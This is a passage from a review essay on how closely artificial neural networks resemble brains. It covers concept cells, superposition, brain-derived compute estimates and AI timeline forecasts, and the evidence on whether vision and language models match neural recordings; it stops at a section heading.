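A single artificial unit does not reproduce the input-output behavior of the cortical cells that people have simulated in detail. It is still unclear how much larger than one unit a model must be to match one of these cells.

### Whether the usual pairing is right

All of this assumes that a unit is the part to compare with a cell. *Deep neural networks as nested dynamical systems*, by Spivak and Hosgood, instead pairs units with synapses and wires with nerve cells. It arrives at this pairing by redrawing the network so that each unit's output wire bends around to enclose its input wires. The wires become boxes that send messages, and the unit becomes the arrangement connecting them, like a manager who hears from several workers, trusts each to a different degree, and revises that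 trust after feedback.

In the redrawn picture, the workers report upwards and never talk to each other. Nerve cells do communicate with each other, so Spivak and Hosgood conclude that standard networks lack a kind of communication that brains have. They argue that adding loops, as in a recurrent network, doesn't fix this because the loops connect the wrong parts. They propose a more general mathematical structure whose parts can exchange messages and change their connections.

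The argument is a useful reminder that drawing a network as circles and arrows isn't evidence for the pairing. But it concerns only form and includes no measurement that would distinguish between the two pairings. Koenig and Negrello (2026), in *The Neuroscience of Transformers*, avoid the question by comparing larger parts. They match a transformer with a cortical column, which is a small vertical block of cortex containing many cells. If that comparison holds up, it won't matter much which part of the network is called a "neuron".

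### One cell, one concept

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quiroga et al., 2005) reports recordings from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight people with epilepsy. Their doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to her in costume as Catwoman, and to her written name. Roughly fifty of the recorded cells and small groups of cells were similarly selective for a particular person, animal, object or landmark. People now call such cells concept cells.

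*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a similar unit in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues drew the comparison with the earlier recordings themselves. They also showed that the link between words and objects affects how the network classifies images. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the network classified the apple as an iPod.

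The comparison has support at the level of responses, since some brain cells and some artificial units respond to a subject across photographs, drawings and text. The reasons they respond this way may well differ. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption matching representations. Concept cells are in a brain region where damage impairs the formation of new memories, and CLIP's units have no comparable role.

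Neither finding shows that a cell responds to only one concept. A patient can look at only about a hundred pictures in a session. Waydo and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse representation in the human medial temporal lobe*, estimated from such recordings that a cell responds to about half a per cent of the things a person can recognise, or 50 to 150 things for someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000. Such a cell would respond, on average, to only half a picture in every hundred, so if it responded at all, it would usually respond to just one and appear specialised. Experimenters can test an artificial unit on millions of images, which quickly reveals what else it responds to. The Spider-Man unit also responds to spiders, which are clearly related, but many units respond to things with no apparent connection. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite one in an image classifier that responds to lipstick and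 wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

### Superposition and mixed selectivity

Units like these are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This can happen in more than one way. Solinsky and Pakhomov stress that a network can store three features along any three independent directions in a space of three units. If the directions don't line up with the units, every unit takes part in every feature. The network can still behave exactly as it would if they did line up, provided that the next weights are changed to match and no nonlinear function comes in between. Nonlinear functions make features line up more closely with single units, but not completely.

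Superposition is a different arrangement, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Take two units and three features, and give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Reading a feature means multiplying each component of the activity by the matching component of the feature's direction, adding the products and setting a negative sum to zero. If only feature 1 is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activity is (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and 0. If all three are present, they cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme saves space, but its readings are wrong when features occur together, so it works well only if they seldom do.

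Neuroscientists say a cell has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of things. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember which two objects they had seen, and in what order. Many cells responded to particular combinations of object and task in a way that no sum of separate responses could explain. Such cells make later decisions easier. For example, a weighted sum of two binary inputs a and b cannot compute XOR, but if another cell responds to the product ab, then a + b − 2ab gives the right answer in all four cases.

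Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity both produce cells or units that respond to puzzling combinations of things. I would keep them apart, though people sometimes treat them as one phenomenon. Superposition squeezes many features into few dimensions, and the resulting overlap is a drawback. Nonlinear mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over more dimensions, which is useful because of the combinations it produces. A system could have both. Telling them apart in a brain requires knowing how many features the cells encode and whether the response to a combination exceeds the sum of the responses to its parts. An experimenter who chooses two or three task variables can check the sum but has nothing close to a full list of features. There is good evidence for mixed selectivity in cortex and for superposition in artificial networks, but whether brains use superposition in the same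 sense is almost untested.

### A feature found in a network before a mouse

Most comparisons of single units start from something neuroscientists know, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports a feature its researchers had not expected. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across a picture, so gravel has high spatial frequency and a blurred background has low spatial frequency. In InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, fifteen units in one layer respond when one side of a small patch has high spatial frequency and the other side has low.

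The researchers checked this with images synthesised to excite the units, with photographs, and with artificial patterns that they rotated step by step. They also examined the weights. Each detector takes input from two groups of earlier units, one responding to fine texture and one to coarse, with excitation and inhibition on opposite sides. The detectors mainly feed units that respond to the boundaries of objects, which makes sense because a sharp object often stands in front of an out-of-focus background. Similar detectors appear about a third of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet. Most of these networks learned from similar photographs, so by Keynes's reasoning they add less evidence than their number suggests. A version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places also contains several candidate detectors, which is stronger evidence. The article suggests that natural vision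 might contain such detectors too.

Five years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described cells that fit the suggestion rather well, though the study was not designed to test it. The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and trained a network to predict each cell's response. They used this "digital twin" to synthesise twenty images per cell that differed from one another as much as possible while still exciting the cell strongly, then showed the images to the same mice.

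For many cells, one part of the visual field needed a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any crop of a certain texture. Images built this way drove the living cells at 86 per cent of the level of the original synthesised images, compared with 31 per cent for images made of texture alone. The texture side had the higher spatial frequency in about 77 per cent of cells and the lower in about 5 per cent. Given scenes made of striped patterns, almost every model cell in the twin responded most to an image containing a boundary, more often one between different frequencies than one between different orientations.

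The twin is itself a convolutional network, so it may have found network-like features for that reason. Showing its images to the mice removes much of this concern, as does getting similar images from a different model design. However, the preference for boundaries in striped scenes has been shown only in the twin. The mouse cells also need a particular pattern on the low-frequency side, while the network's detectors apparently accept low frequency in general. The evidence supports the comparison for the basic response to a contrast of frequencies across a boundary, but nobody has shown that mouse cells build this response from separate fine-texture and coarse-texture inputs.

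It is still a better result than most, because researchers took the idea from the network to the brain. The network's feature was on record before the mouse data appeared, so nobody could have chosen it to match the data.

### Counting synapses and operations

A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 1.75 × 10¹¹ weights, roughly 600 to 6,000 times fewer. How much this ratio matters, if at all, depends on whether a weight has the same function as a synapse, and on how efficiently each system uses its weights or synapses.

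Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), uses several methods. The most direct counts synaptic events. If each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. At 1 to 100 operations (single additions or multiplications) per event, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed.

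The single-cell results can also be used to estimate how much computation it would take to imitate neurons. This estimate assumes that every cell needs its own imitator, that the imitator updates once per millisecond, and that each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per update. An imitator with 10 million weights then needs 2 × 10⁷ × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cortex.

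| Imitator of one cell | Weights | Operations per second, cortex | Operations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10 million | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM (a standard recurrent network) | 266,000 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Leaky-memory model | 53,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Leaky-memory model with branches | 8,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1 × 10¹⁸ |

Taken at face value, the 2020 result raises Carlsmith's central figure about two-million-fold. The 2023 result lowers that by a factor of 1,250 by imitating the same cell more efficiently. Even the figure in the last row is above 10¹⁷, but these figures probably overstate how much computation a brain-like system needs. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with far fewer inputs than the simulated one. The models also update every millisecond whether or not a spike arrives, and they reproduce the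 cell's voltage perhaps more precisely than the rest of the brain requires. Carlsmith asked how much computation would match the brain's performance, which might take much less than copying its cells.

The same experiment multiplies the estimate of the brain's computation, but it leaves the number of weights a brain learns close to its number of synapses, with perhaps a little added for where on the dendrite each synapse sits. Beniaguev and colleagues note that learning in the real cell would change only the synapses, which correspond to the input layer of the imitating network. The deeper layers describe how that type of cell works and would stay fixed, so one set of them could serve millions of cells.

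### Forecasts from biological anchors

Estimates like Carlsmith's became important because people used them to predict when AI would transform the world. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which defines TAI, or transformative AI, as AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford it, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets.

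Each anchor uses biology in a different way to estimate the computation needed for training. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ operations that a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would carry out in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is the total computation of all the nervous systems in our ancestry, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra put most weight on anchors between these extremes. They assume a network that needs about as much computation to run as a brain, and estimate its training computation from how training computation grows in machine learning. Her median date was around 2050.

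Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one figure is almost no use for estimating the other. Holden Karnofsky replied that the figures are still useful as rough bounds, though nobody should expect a match. I think his reply is right about the high anchors but weaker for the low one, the computation in a human lifetime. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, about twenty times the lifetime figure. GPT-4 was still not a substitute for an adult at most jobs, so passing that figure was not sufficient with the methods of the time.

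The uncertainty about single cells has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If the computation that a given budget buys, adjusted for better algorithms, triples every year, a requirement 1,000 times larger delays the date by log 1000 / log 3, or about 6.3 years. If it grows tenfold a year, the delay is 3 years. The date depends most on this growth rate, which is where the forecast went wrong. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated a halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years gives a 16-fold saving, while halving every eight months gives about a 33,000-fold saving.

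Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022. By 2025, prominent forecasters were relying on other evidence. The timelines forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027* extrapolated the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credited Cotra's report with getting much of the picture right, but judged that its headline date was no longer plausible, and blamed mainly its estimate of algorithmic progress. None of this shows whether the report's figure for the brain is right, since a forecast can miss because of its growth rates even when that figure is sound, or come out right because two errors cancel.

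A direct test would compare a brain and a network that do the same job equally well, and count the operations each requires. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec came closest to this. He estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that number to get roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. But this scaling assumes that the rest of the brain computes as much for its size as the retina does, which is in doubt.

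Small nervous systems look more promising, and the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that nobody can yet simulate its nervous system probably because single neurons are so complex. But even with 10 million weights per neuron, the whole worm would need about 3 billion, fewer than many language models have. A more likely obstacle is that the worm's wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly they connect or how each cell responds. Without this information, researchers can't say which of the worm's operations matter to its behaviour, and they know far less about the human brain. The numerical comparison remains essentially untested for whole brains.

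## Do vision networks represent images as the brain does?

Object recognition is the best-studied comparison between brains and networks. The claim is that a network trained to recognise objects comes to represent images as the primate ventral stream does, stage by stage. The ventral stream is the visual pathway that runs from area V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). If the claim is right, activity in the network should resemble activity in the brain, and the order should match too, with early layers resembling V1 and late layers resembling IT. Either part of the claim could fail without the other.

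### The 2014 result

Neuroscientists had good models of V1, where many cells respond to edges, long before they could predict much about IT. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that were good at recognising objects, then checked whether those networks also predicted responses in IT.

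Researchers recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 128 in visual area V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. Every image showed a computer-rendered object, such as a boat or a face, at varying sizes, positions and angles against an unrelated background. The researchers then ran the same images through almost 6,000 small convolutional networks, which had random weights and differed in 57 design settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the patch that feeds each unit. Among designs drawn at random, those that separated the eight object categories better also predicted IT responses better (r = 0.55). Among designs that a search had selected for recognition alone, the correlation was 0.78. The best of the designs selected for recognition predicted IT responses as well as networks selected for predicting them.

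Yamins and colleagues next built a four-layer network, tuned on a different set of objects, that recognised the test objects about as accurately as people do. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance (the part that isn't noise) in responses at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted V4 best, at 51.7 per cent.

Many IT cells respond partly by category, so the network might have predicted their responses only because its activity carries information about what is in the picture. Yamins and colleagues tested this by giving the regression the correct labels instead of network activity. The labels predicted IT responses better than chance but clearly less well than the network did, and they predicted almost nothing in V4.

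The evidence is more mixed on whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of the brain's visual areas. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports the usual pattern, in which the first half of a network's layers predicts V4 better and the second half predicts IT better. According to *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 matches a later layer than V1 does for most training tasks. For an untrained network, and for networks trained on a few of the tasks, such as jigsaw puzzles, both areas match the same layer, so depth alone doesn't produce the order. Sexton and Love, however, found that every area of the ventral stream matches late layers best.

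*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained directly on human fMRI data from visual areas V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area could predict activity in all four without learning a hierarchy. Predicting every area well is therefore weak evidence that a network processes images in the same stages as the brain.

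### What happened as networks improved

In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues turned this kind of test into a public ranking, Brain-Score. Anyone can submit a network, and the site scores it against private recordings and behavioural data. The early results supported the idea that better recognition brings a better match, but the link weakened among networks that scored above about 70 per cent on ImageNet. In this standard test, a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

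Five years later, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the link had reversed. Among 104 networks with Brain-Score results, the more accurate ones had become worse at predicting IT in all three datasets checked. The researchers then tested 135 networks on other recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys had fixated on different points of the same photographs, so the researchers could map which parts of a picture made each cell respond. The cells responded to faces, to other objects, and to context associated with faces. In highly accurate networks, the best-matching units often responded to the background instead. One network with 84.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the cells' responses no better than another with 74.3 per cent.

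These recordings alone would be weak evidence, since they cover 95 cells from face-selective patches and only 14 photographs per monkey. In a more informative part of the same study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of a picture other than those people had marked as important. These "harmonised" networks predicted the cells' responses better than any of the others. Their designs were standard, so the mismatch seems to come mostly from training.

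Han and colleagues had found that AlexNet predicts the brain about as well as it predicts another AlexNet, so scores might level off simply because the regression can't produce higher ones. The harmonised networks' results show that it could produce higher scores in these recordings.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found the same reversal in several hundred networks, 111 of which were about as accurate as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data tended to match IT better. Among the more accurate ones, none of the factors the researchers examined (size, depth, design and training data) explained why some matched better than others.

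*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that as networks and training sets grew, the match to neural activity levelled off rather than declined, while the match to behaviour kept improving. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), larger versions of DINOv3, a family of networks that Meta trained without labels, appeared to predict activity in higher-level areas of the human brain more accurately. But in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), the DINOv3 version with 7 billion weights scored 0.12 against human ventral visual cortex, while a much smaller version scored 0.13 and EfficientNet-b1, a small network from 2019, scored 0.18.

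These studies used different brains, images and scoring methods, so it isn't clear whether the match falls, stays flat or rises slowly as networks get larger. But they cast doubt on choosing a model of IT by how well it recognises objects. That approach looked promising in 2014, when the network that recognised objects best was also likely to be the best model of IT.

### Comparing patterns across regions

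*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with 19 visual regions of the brain, using scans of ten people watching over 1,000 three-second video clips. It found that ordinary scores barely distinguished the leading networks. V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting missing parts of videos, did best overall. CLIP and a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes were also among the best.

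With regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This is only weak evidence that they pass the NeuroAI Turing Test, because one person's fMRI data are noisy, which makes a single brain a poor predictor. The average brain activity of the other nine people set a substantially higher standard.

The new test concerns how each region relates to all the others. V1 in one person should resemble V1 in someone else most, V2 a little less, and an area for motion such as MT less again. A network layer that stands in for V1 ought to show the same pattern. Suppose that only four regions exist, and that the similarity scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

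| | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Network A's best layer for V1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network B's best layer for V1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Network A's row correlates with the brain's at 0.99, while network B's correlates at −0.35. An ordinary benchmark would not show this difference, because both networks score 0.6 as models of V1.

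Höfling and colleagues computed such rows over all 19 regions, mostly using representational similarity analysis. Each region had a distinct pattern that was highly consistent between people. No network matched these patterns as closely as people's brains matched each other. The networks with the best ordinary scores often weren't the best on patterns, and the V-JEPA networks did badly on patterns for most regions. The V-JEPA networks' ordinary scores also varied between regions. The highest-scoring version reached 86 per cent of the similarity between two people in V6, an area on the upper (dorsal) visual pathway, but only 30 per cent in a face-selective region. For most regions, few networks were among the best on both measures.

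The test may be slightly unfair to networks. It matches each brain region with a single layer, but if a region does the work of several layers, no single layer would reproduce its pattern. The researchers also averaged the networks' activity over each clip, which discards timing. To check the brain patterns, they compared them with the density of nerve fibres between regions in 1,065 other people. The two agreed better than chance in six of the 19 regions, so the anatomy supports the patterns in those regions but isn't evidence for or against them in the rest. Even so, the test has an advantage over the usual benchmarks because it distinguishes brains, which pass it, from networks that fail it despite excellent benchmark scores.

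### Texture and shape

Behavioural tests can separate features that occur together in ordinary photographs. A photograph of a cat contains both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which one a network used. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape about 96 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the figure was 22 per cent. It rose to 81 per cent when the same design was trained on photographs repainted in random styles, which made texture an unreliable clue.

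The gap between networks and people has shrunk a great deal in later models. Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87 per cent for their largest network. Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier and measured 99 per cent, slightly more than people. Texture bias therefore results from certain ways of training networks, and the 2019 figure does not describe networks in general.

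### Which images go wrong

Two systems can be equally accurate and fail on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. In the earlier example, a person and a network each misname 10 images out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of images. If they share eight errors, they agree on 96 per cent, and κ is 0.14 / 0.18, or about 0.78. If they share only one error, κ is 0.

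In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks of different designs made very similar errors to one another, but their errors matched people's only slightly more often than expected by chance. The group's follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), used 85,120 responses from 90 people to distorted and unusual images. By then the best networks were more accurate than people on most of these image sets. Networks trained on far more data also made errors more like people's, but a substantial gap remained.

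### Adversarial images

Researchers call pictures like the altered panda that a network labels a gibbon adversarial images. People usually see nothing wrong with such pictures, but the changes can still influence their judgments. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The effect on people was small, whereas similar changes can reverse a network's answer.

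Training networks on adversarial images can make them more stable. In *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used both ordinary and adversarially trained networks to design small changes to photographs. Changes designed with the adversarially trained networks often made people name a different object, while changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks hardly affected what people reported. The adversarially trained networks had evidently learned something about which small changes matter to human vision.

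Single neurons are less stable than an animal's behaviour might suggest. Guo and colleagues (2022) designed images to disrupt the responses of neurons in monkey IT, and found them about as easy to disrupt as units in adversarially trained networks. If this result holds up, the brain's stability may depend on how later stages combine the responses of many neurons, and a network that copied IT perfectly could still lack that stability.

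### Images that only people can tell apart

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances*, Feather and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted the pixels until one layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a chosen photograph. Later layers then respond to the two pictures in nearly the same way, and the network gives both the same label. If the network groups images as people do, people should also recognise the new picture.

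People mostly couldn't recognise pictures generated to produce the same activity in a network as a natural image. Pictures matched at early layers were recognisable, but those matched at late layers often looked like noise or meaningless texture. This happened across many designs and training methods, and in networks for sound as well as vision. Other networks usually failed to recognise the pictures too, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Adversarial training made the pictures easier for people to recognise but didn't remove the difference between networks and people.

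Brain scores can easily miss a failure like this because they are computed on natural images. A network can respond much as IT does to every photograph in the benchmark and still treat a photograph and a patch of noise as identical.

### Do hard tasks leave only one kind of solution?

If all these differences are real, Yamins and Nayebi's argument that hard tasks have few solutions needs to be reconsidered. Cao and Yamins (2024) named this argument the contravariance principle.

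The 2026 theory gives "hard" an exact meaning. A unit of the common kind that turns negative sums into zero counts as used if its sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer takes its output. The difficulty of a task at a given layer is m, the smallest number of used units with which any network of that general design can do it. Suppose two networks' activities are exact linear functions of each other at that layer and the next, with the relevant units in use. If the layer has d units, then

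share of units that match one to one ≥ m / d

The proof relies on each used unit bending the network's function where the unit's sum crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or tilt the function but can't remove these bends, so the bends in the two networks must be in the same places.

If a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60 per cent of the layer's units must match. Widening the layer to 10,000 units for the same task lowers that guaranteed share to 6 per cent. Engineers have improved recognition largely by making networks bigger, so the guaranteed share may well have fallen as accuracy rose.

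On a simple reading, the principle predicts that networks will become more like the brain as they get better at recognition, and for a while they did. A defender can explain the later results by saying that large networks have many spare units, that brains didn't evolve to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, and that the last few percentage points of accuracy may come from clues such as watermarks and backgrounds. These explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that high benchmark accuracy is no longer a reason to expect a particular network to resemble the brain.

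The harmonised networks fit the principle least well. They recognise objects roughly as well as ordinary networks do while relying on different parts of the picture, so networks can reach that accuracy on ImageNet in at least two different ways. The errors that convolutional networks share pose a different problem, because they show that these networks did converge, as the principle suggests, but on a solution unlike people's.

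Höfling and colleagues offer an explanation for the early success that doesn't depend on the principle. Natural images have strong regularities, and any system that adapts to them may develop similar general-purpose features. Networks and brains could then match moderately well even if they recognise objects differently.

### The dispute over what the scores explain

Bowers and colleagues (2022) criticize the comparison most broadly in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They argue that benchmarks such as Brain-Score measure only how well a network predicts responses to a set of images, without varying one feature at a time to find out what drives the prediction. Because shape and texture are usually correlated in photographs, a network that relies on texture could predict the responses of cells that respond to shape. They add that networks account for almost no results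 from psychological research on vision.

The criticism applies to the 2014 experiment. Its control with category labels ruled out one confound, but the objects' shapes and surfaces still varied together.

The claim about psychology is too strong. In *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024) tested 32 networks for 15 effects known from people or monkeys, using the kind of controlled images that Bowers and colleagues ask for. Some effects appeared in every network design. For example, people confuse a picture with its left-right mirror image more easily than with its upside-down mirror image, and the networks also represented the left-right pair as more similar. Other effects depended on training. Only networks trained on faces showed the Thatcher effect, in which people easily notice inverted eyes and an inverted mouth in an upright face but not in an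 upside-down one. Networks of nearly every design lacked human-like sensitivity to three-dimensional shape and to the relative size of parts, and no network showed all 15 effects.

Several replies to Bowers and colleagues appeared alongside their article. DiCarlo and colleagues argued that a theory of vision should take actual images as input and be compared with others on a common scale, which many theories from psychology can't do. Like Doerig and colleagues, Golan and colleagues argued that the failure of one network doesn't refute the rest. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, think the two sides are often answering different questions. In their view, texture bias is a serious objection to a particular network as an account of how people categorise objects, but it doesn't settle whether that network explains something else, such as the order of processing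 stages.

The replies make a good case for continuing to build such models. They give much less support to the critics' main target, the inference that a network with a high score sees the way the brain does. Work on texture bias suggests that controlled tests and network models are useful together, because a controlled test revealed the bias and changes in training then reduced it.

### Status at coarse and fine levels

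The evidence supports the comparison at a coarse level. The activity of networks trained on recognition predicts responses in visual areas V4 and IT far better than earlier models could, and category labels don't account for this. The evidence is mixed on whether the networks' layers correspond in order to the brain's visual areas, because the result depends on the training task and on the method of matching layers to areas.

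Tests so far contradict the finer claim that vision networks rely on the same features as people and treat the same images as alike. This could change, because some networks now rely on shape nearly as much as people do, and networks have caught up with people in robustness to distortion. For now, the fact that people see two pictures as the same object is only modest evidence that a network will classify them as the same, and this evidence is weakest for pictures unlike any in the network's training data.

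## Do language models represent language as the brain does?

In the best-known comparison between language models and the brain, one model explained all of the brain activity that any model could have explained. People draw two conclusions from results like this. One is that language models represent language as the brain does, and that their activity predicts brain activity because both encode the same things about words and sentences. The other is that the brain works as language models do, by constantly predicting the next word. These conclusions need separate tests, because a brain might encode words much as a model does without ever predicting them, or it might predict words using representations quite unlike a model's.

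### A perfect score

Schrimpf and colleagues, who had earlier built Brain-Score for vision, published this comparison in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). They ran 43 models on the text from three existing sets of brain recordings, then fitted encoding models to activity in the areas that respond most to language.

| Recording | People | Material | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 10 | Short passages, read one sentence at a time | 627 sentences |
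| Electrodes on the brain | 5 | 52 sentences, read one word at a time | 416 words |
| fMRI | 5 | Eight stories, heard | 1,317 scans |

The best model was GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, and it reached the noise ceiling on one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Untrained transformers also scored surprisingly well, which suggested that the design itself might be somewhat brain-like. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) calls the Schrimpf study the most cited of its kind and mostly explains why the study's main results don't hold up.

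### When neighbouring moments give the answer away

Schrimpf and colleagues chose their test data at random, so the regression could be trained on three sentences of a passage and tested on the fourth. This is a problem because brain recordings change slowly. The blood signal in fMRI takes seconds to rise and fall, and a reader's attention may drift, so neighbouring measurements are similar partly for reasons unrelated to the text.

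The numbers below are invented responses at one point in the brain to four passages of four sentences each. The test holds out one sentence from each passage, and a very simple rule predicts the response to it by averaging the responses to the sentences just before and after it.

| Passage | Responses in order | Held out | Guess | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 10, 9, 11 | Second | 8.5 | 10 |
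| 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | Third | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6, 5, 7, 6 | Second | 6.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 5, 3 | Third | 4.5 | 5 |

The guesses correlate with the recorded values at 0.82, even though the rule ignores every word in the passages. If the experimenter holds out whole passages instead, the test sentences have no neighbours in the training data, so the rule can only give them all the same average and predicts none of the differences between them.

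Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model on this principle. It gives each passage its own set of numbers and nearby sentences similar numbers, and it contains no information about language. With random splits, it predicted the passage recordings better than GPT-2 XL. Hadidi and colleagues then tested all three sets of recordings and several ways of extracting activity from the network, and GPT-2 XL never predicted significantly better than this timing model.

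The two models might have predicted different parts of the signal, so the researchers also measured the overlap:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple model) / R² of language model

R² is the fraction of the variation that a model explains. If the simple model explains 3.0 per cent, the language model 3.5 per cent and the two together 3.7 per cent, the language model adds 0.7 percentage points. That is 20 per cent of the 3.5 it explains alone, so the simple model accounts for the other 80 per cent. In the real data, the timing model accounted for over 80 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, over half in the electrode recordings and nearly all in the stories. Some of this overlap may still reflect language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic, and these recordings can't separate the effect of topic from that of timing.

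When the test held out whole passages, sentences or stories, GPT-2 XL's scores fell but stayed above zero. In the passage recordings, the best-scoring layers were the early and late ones under random splits, but the middle ones under the stricter test. Researchers who use random splits to pick the best layer may therefore analyse the wrong part of the network. Random splits are not typical of the field, though. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other language recordings, and only one had split its data at random.

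### Length, position and single words

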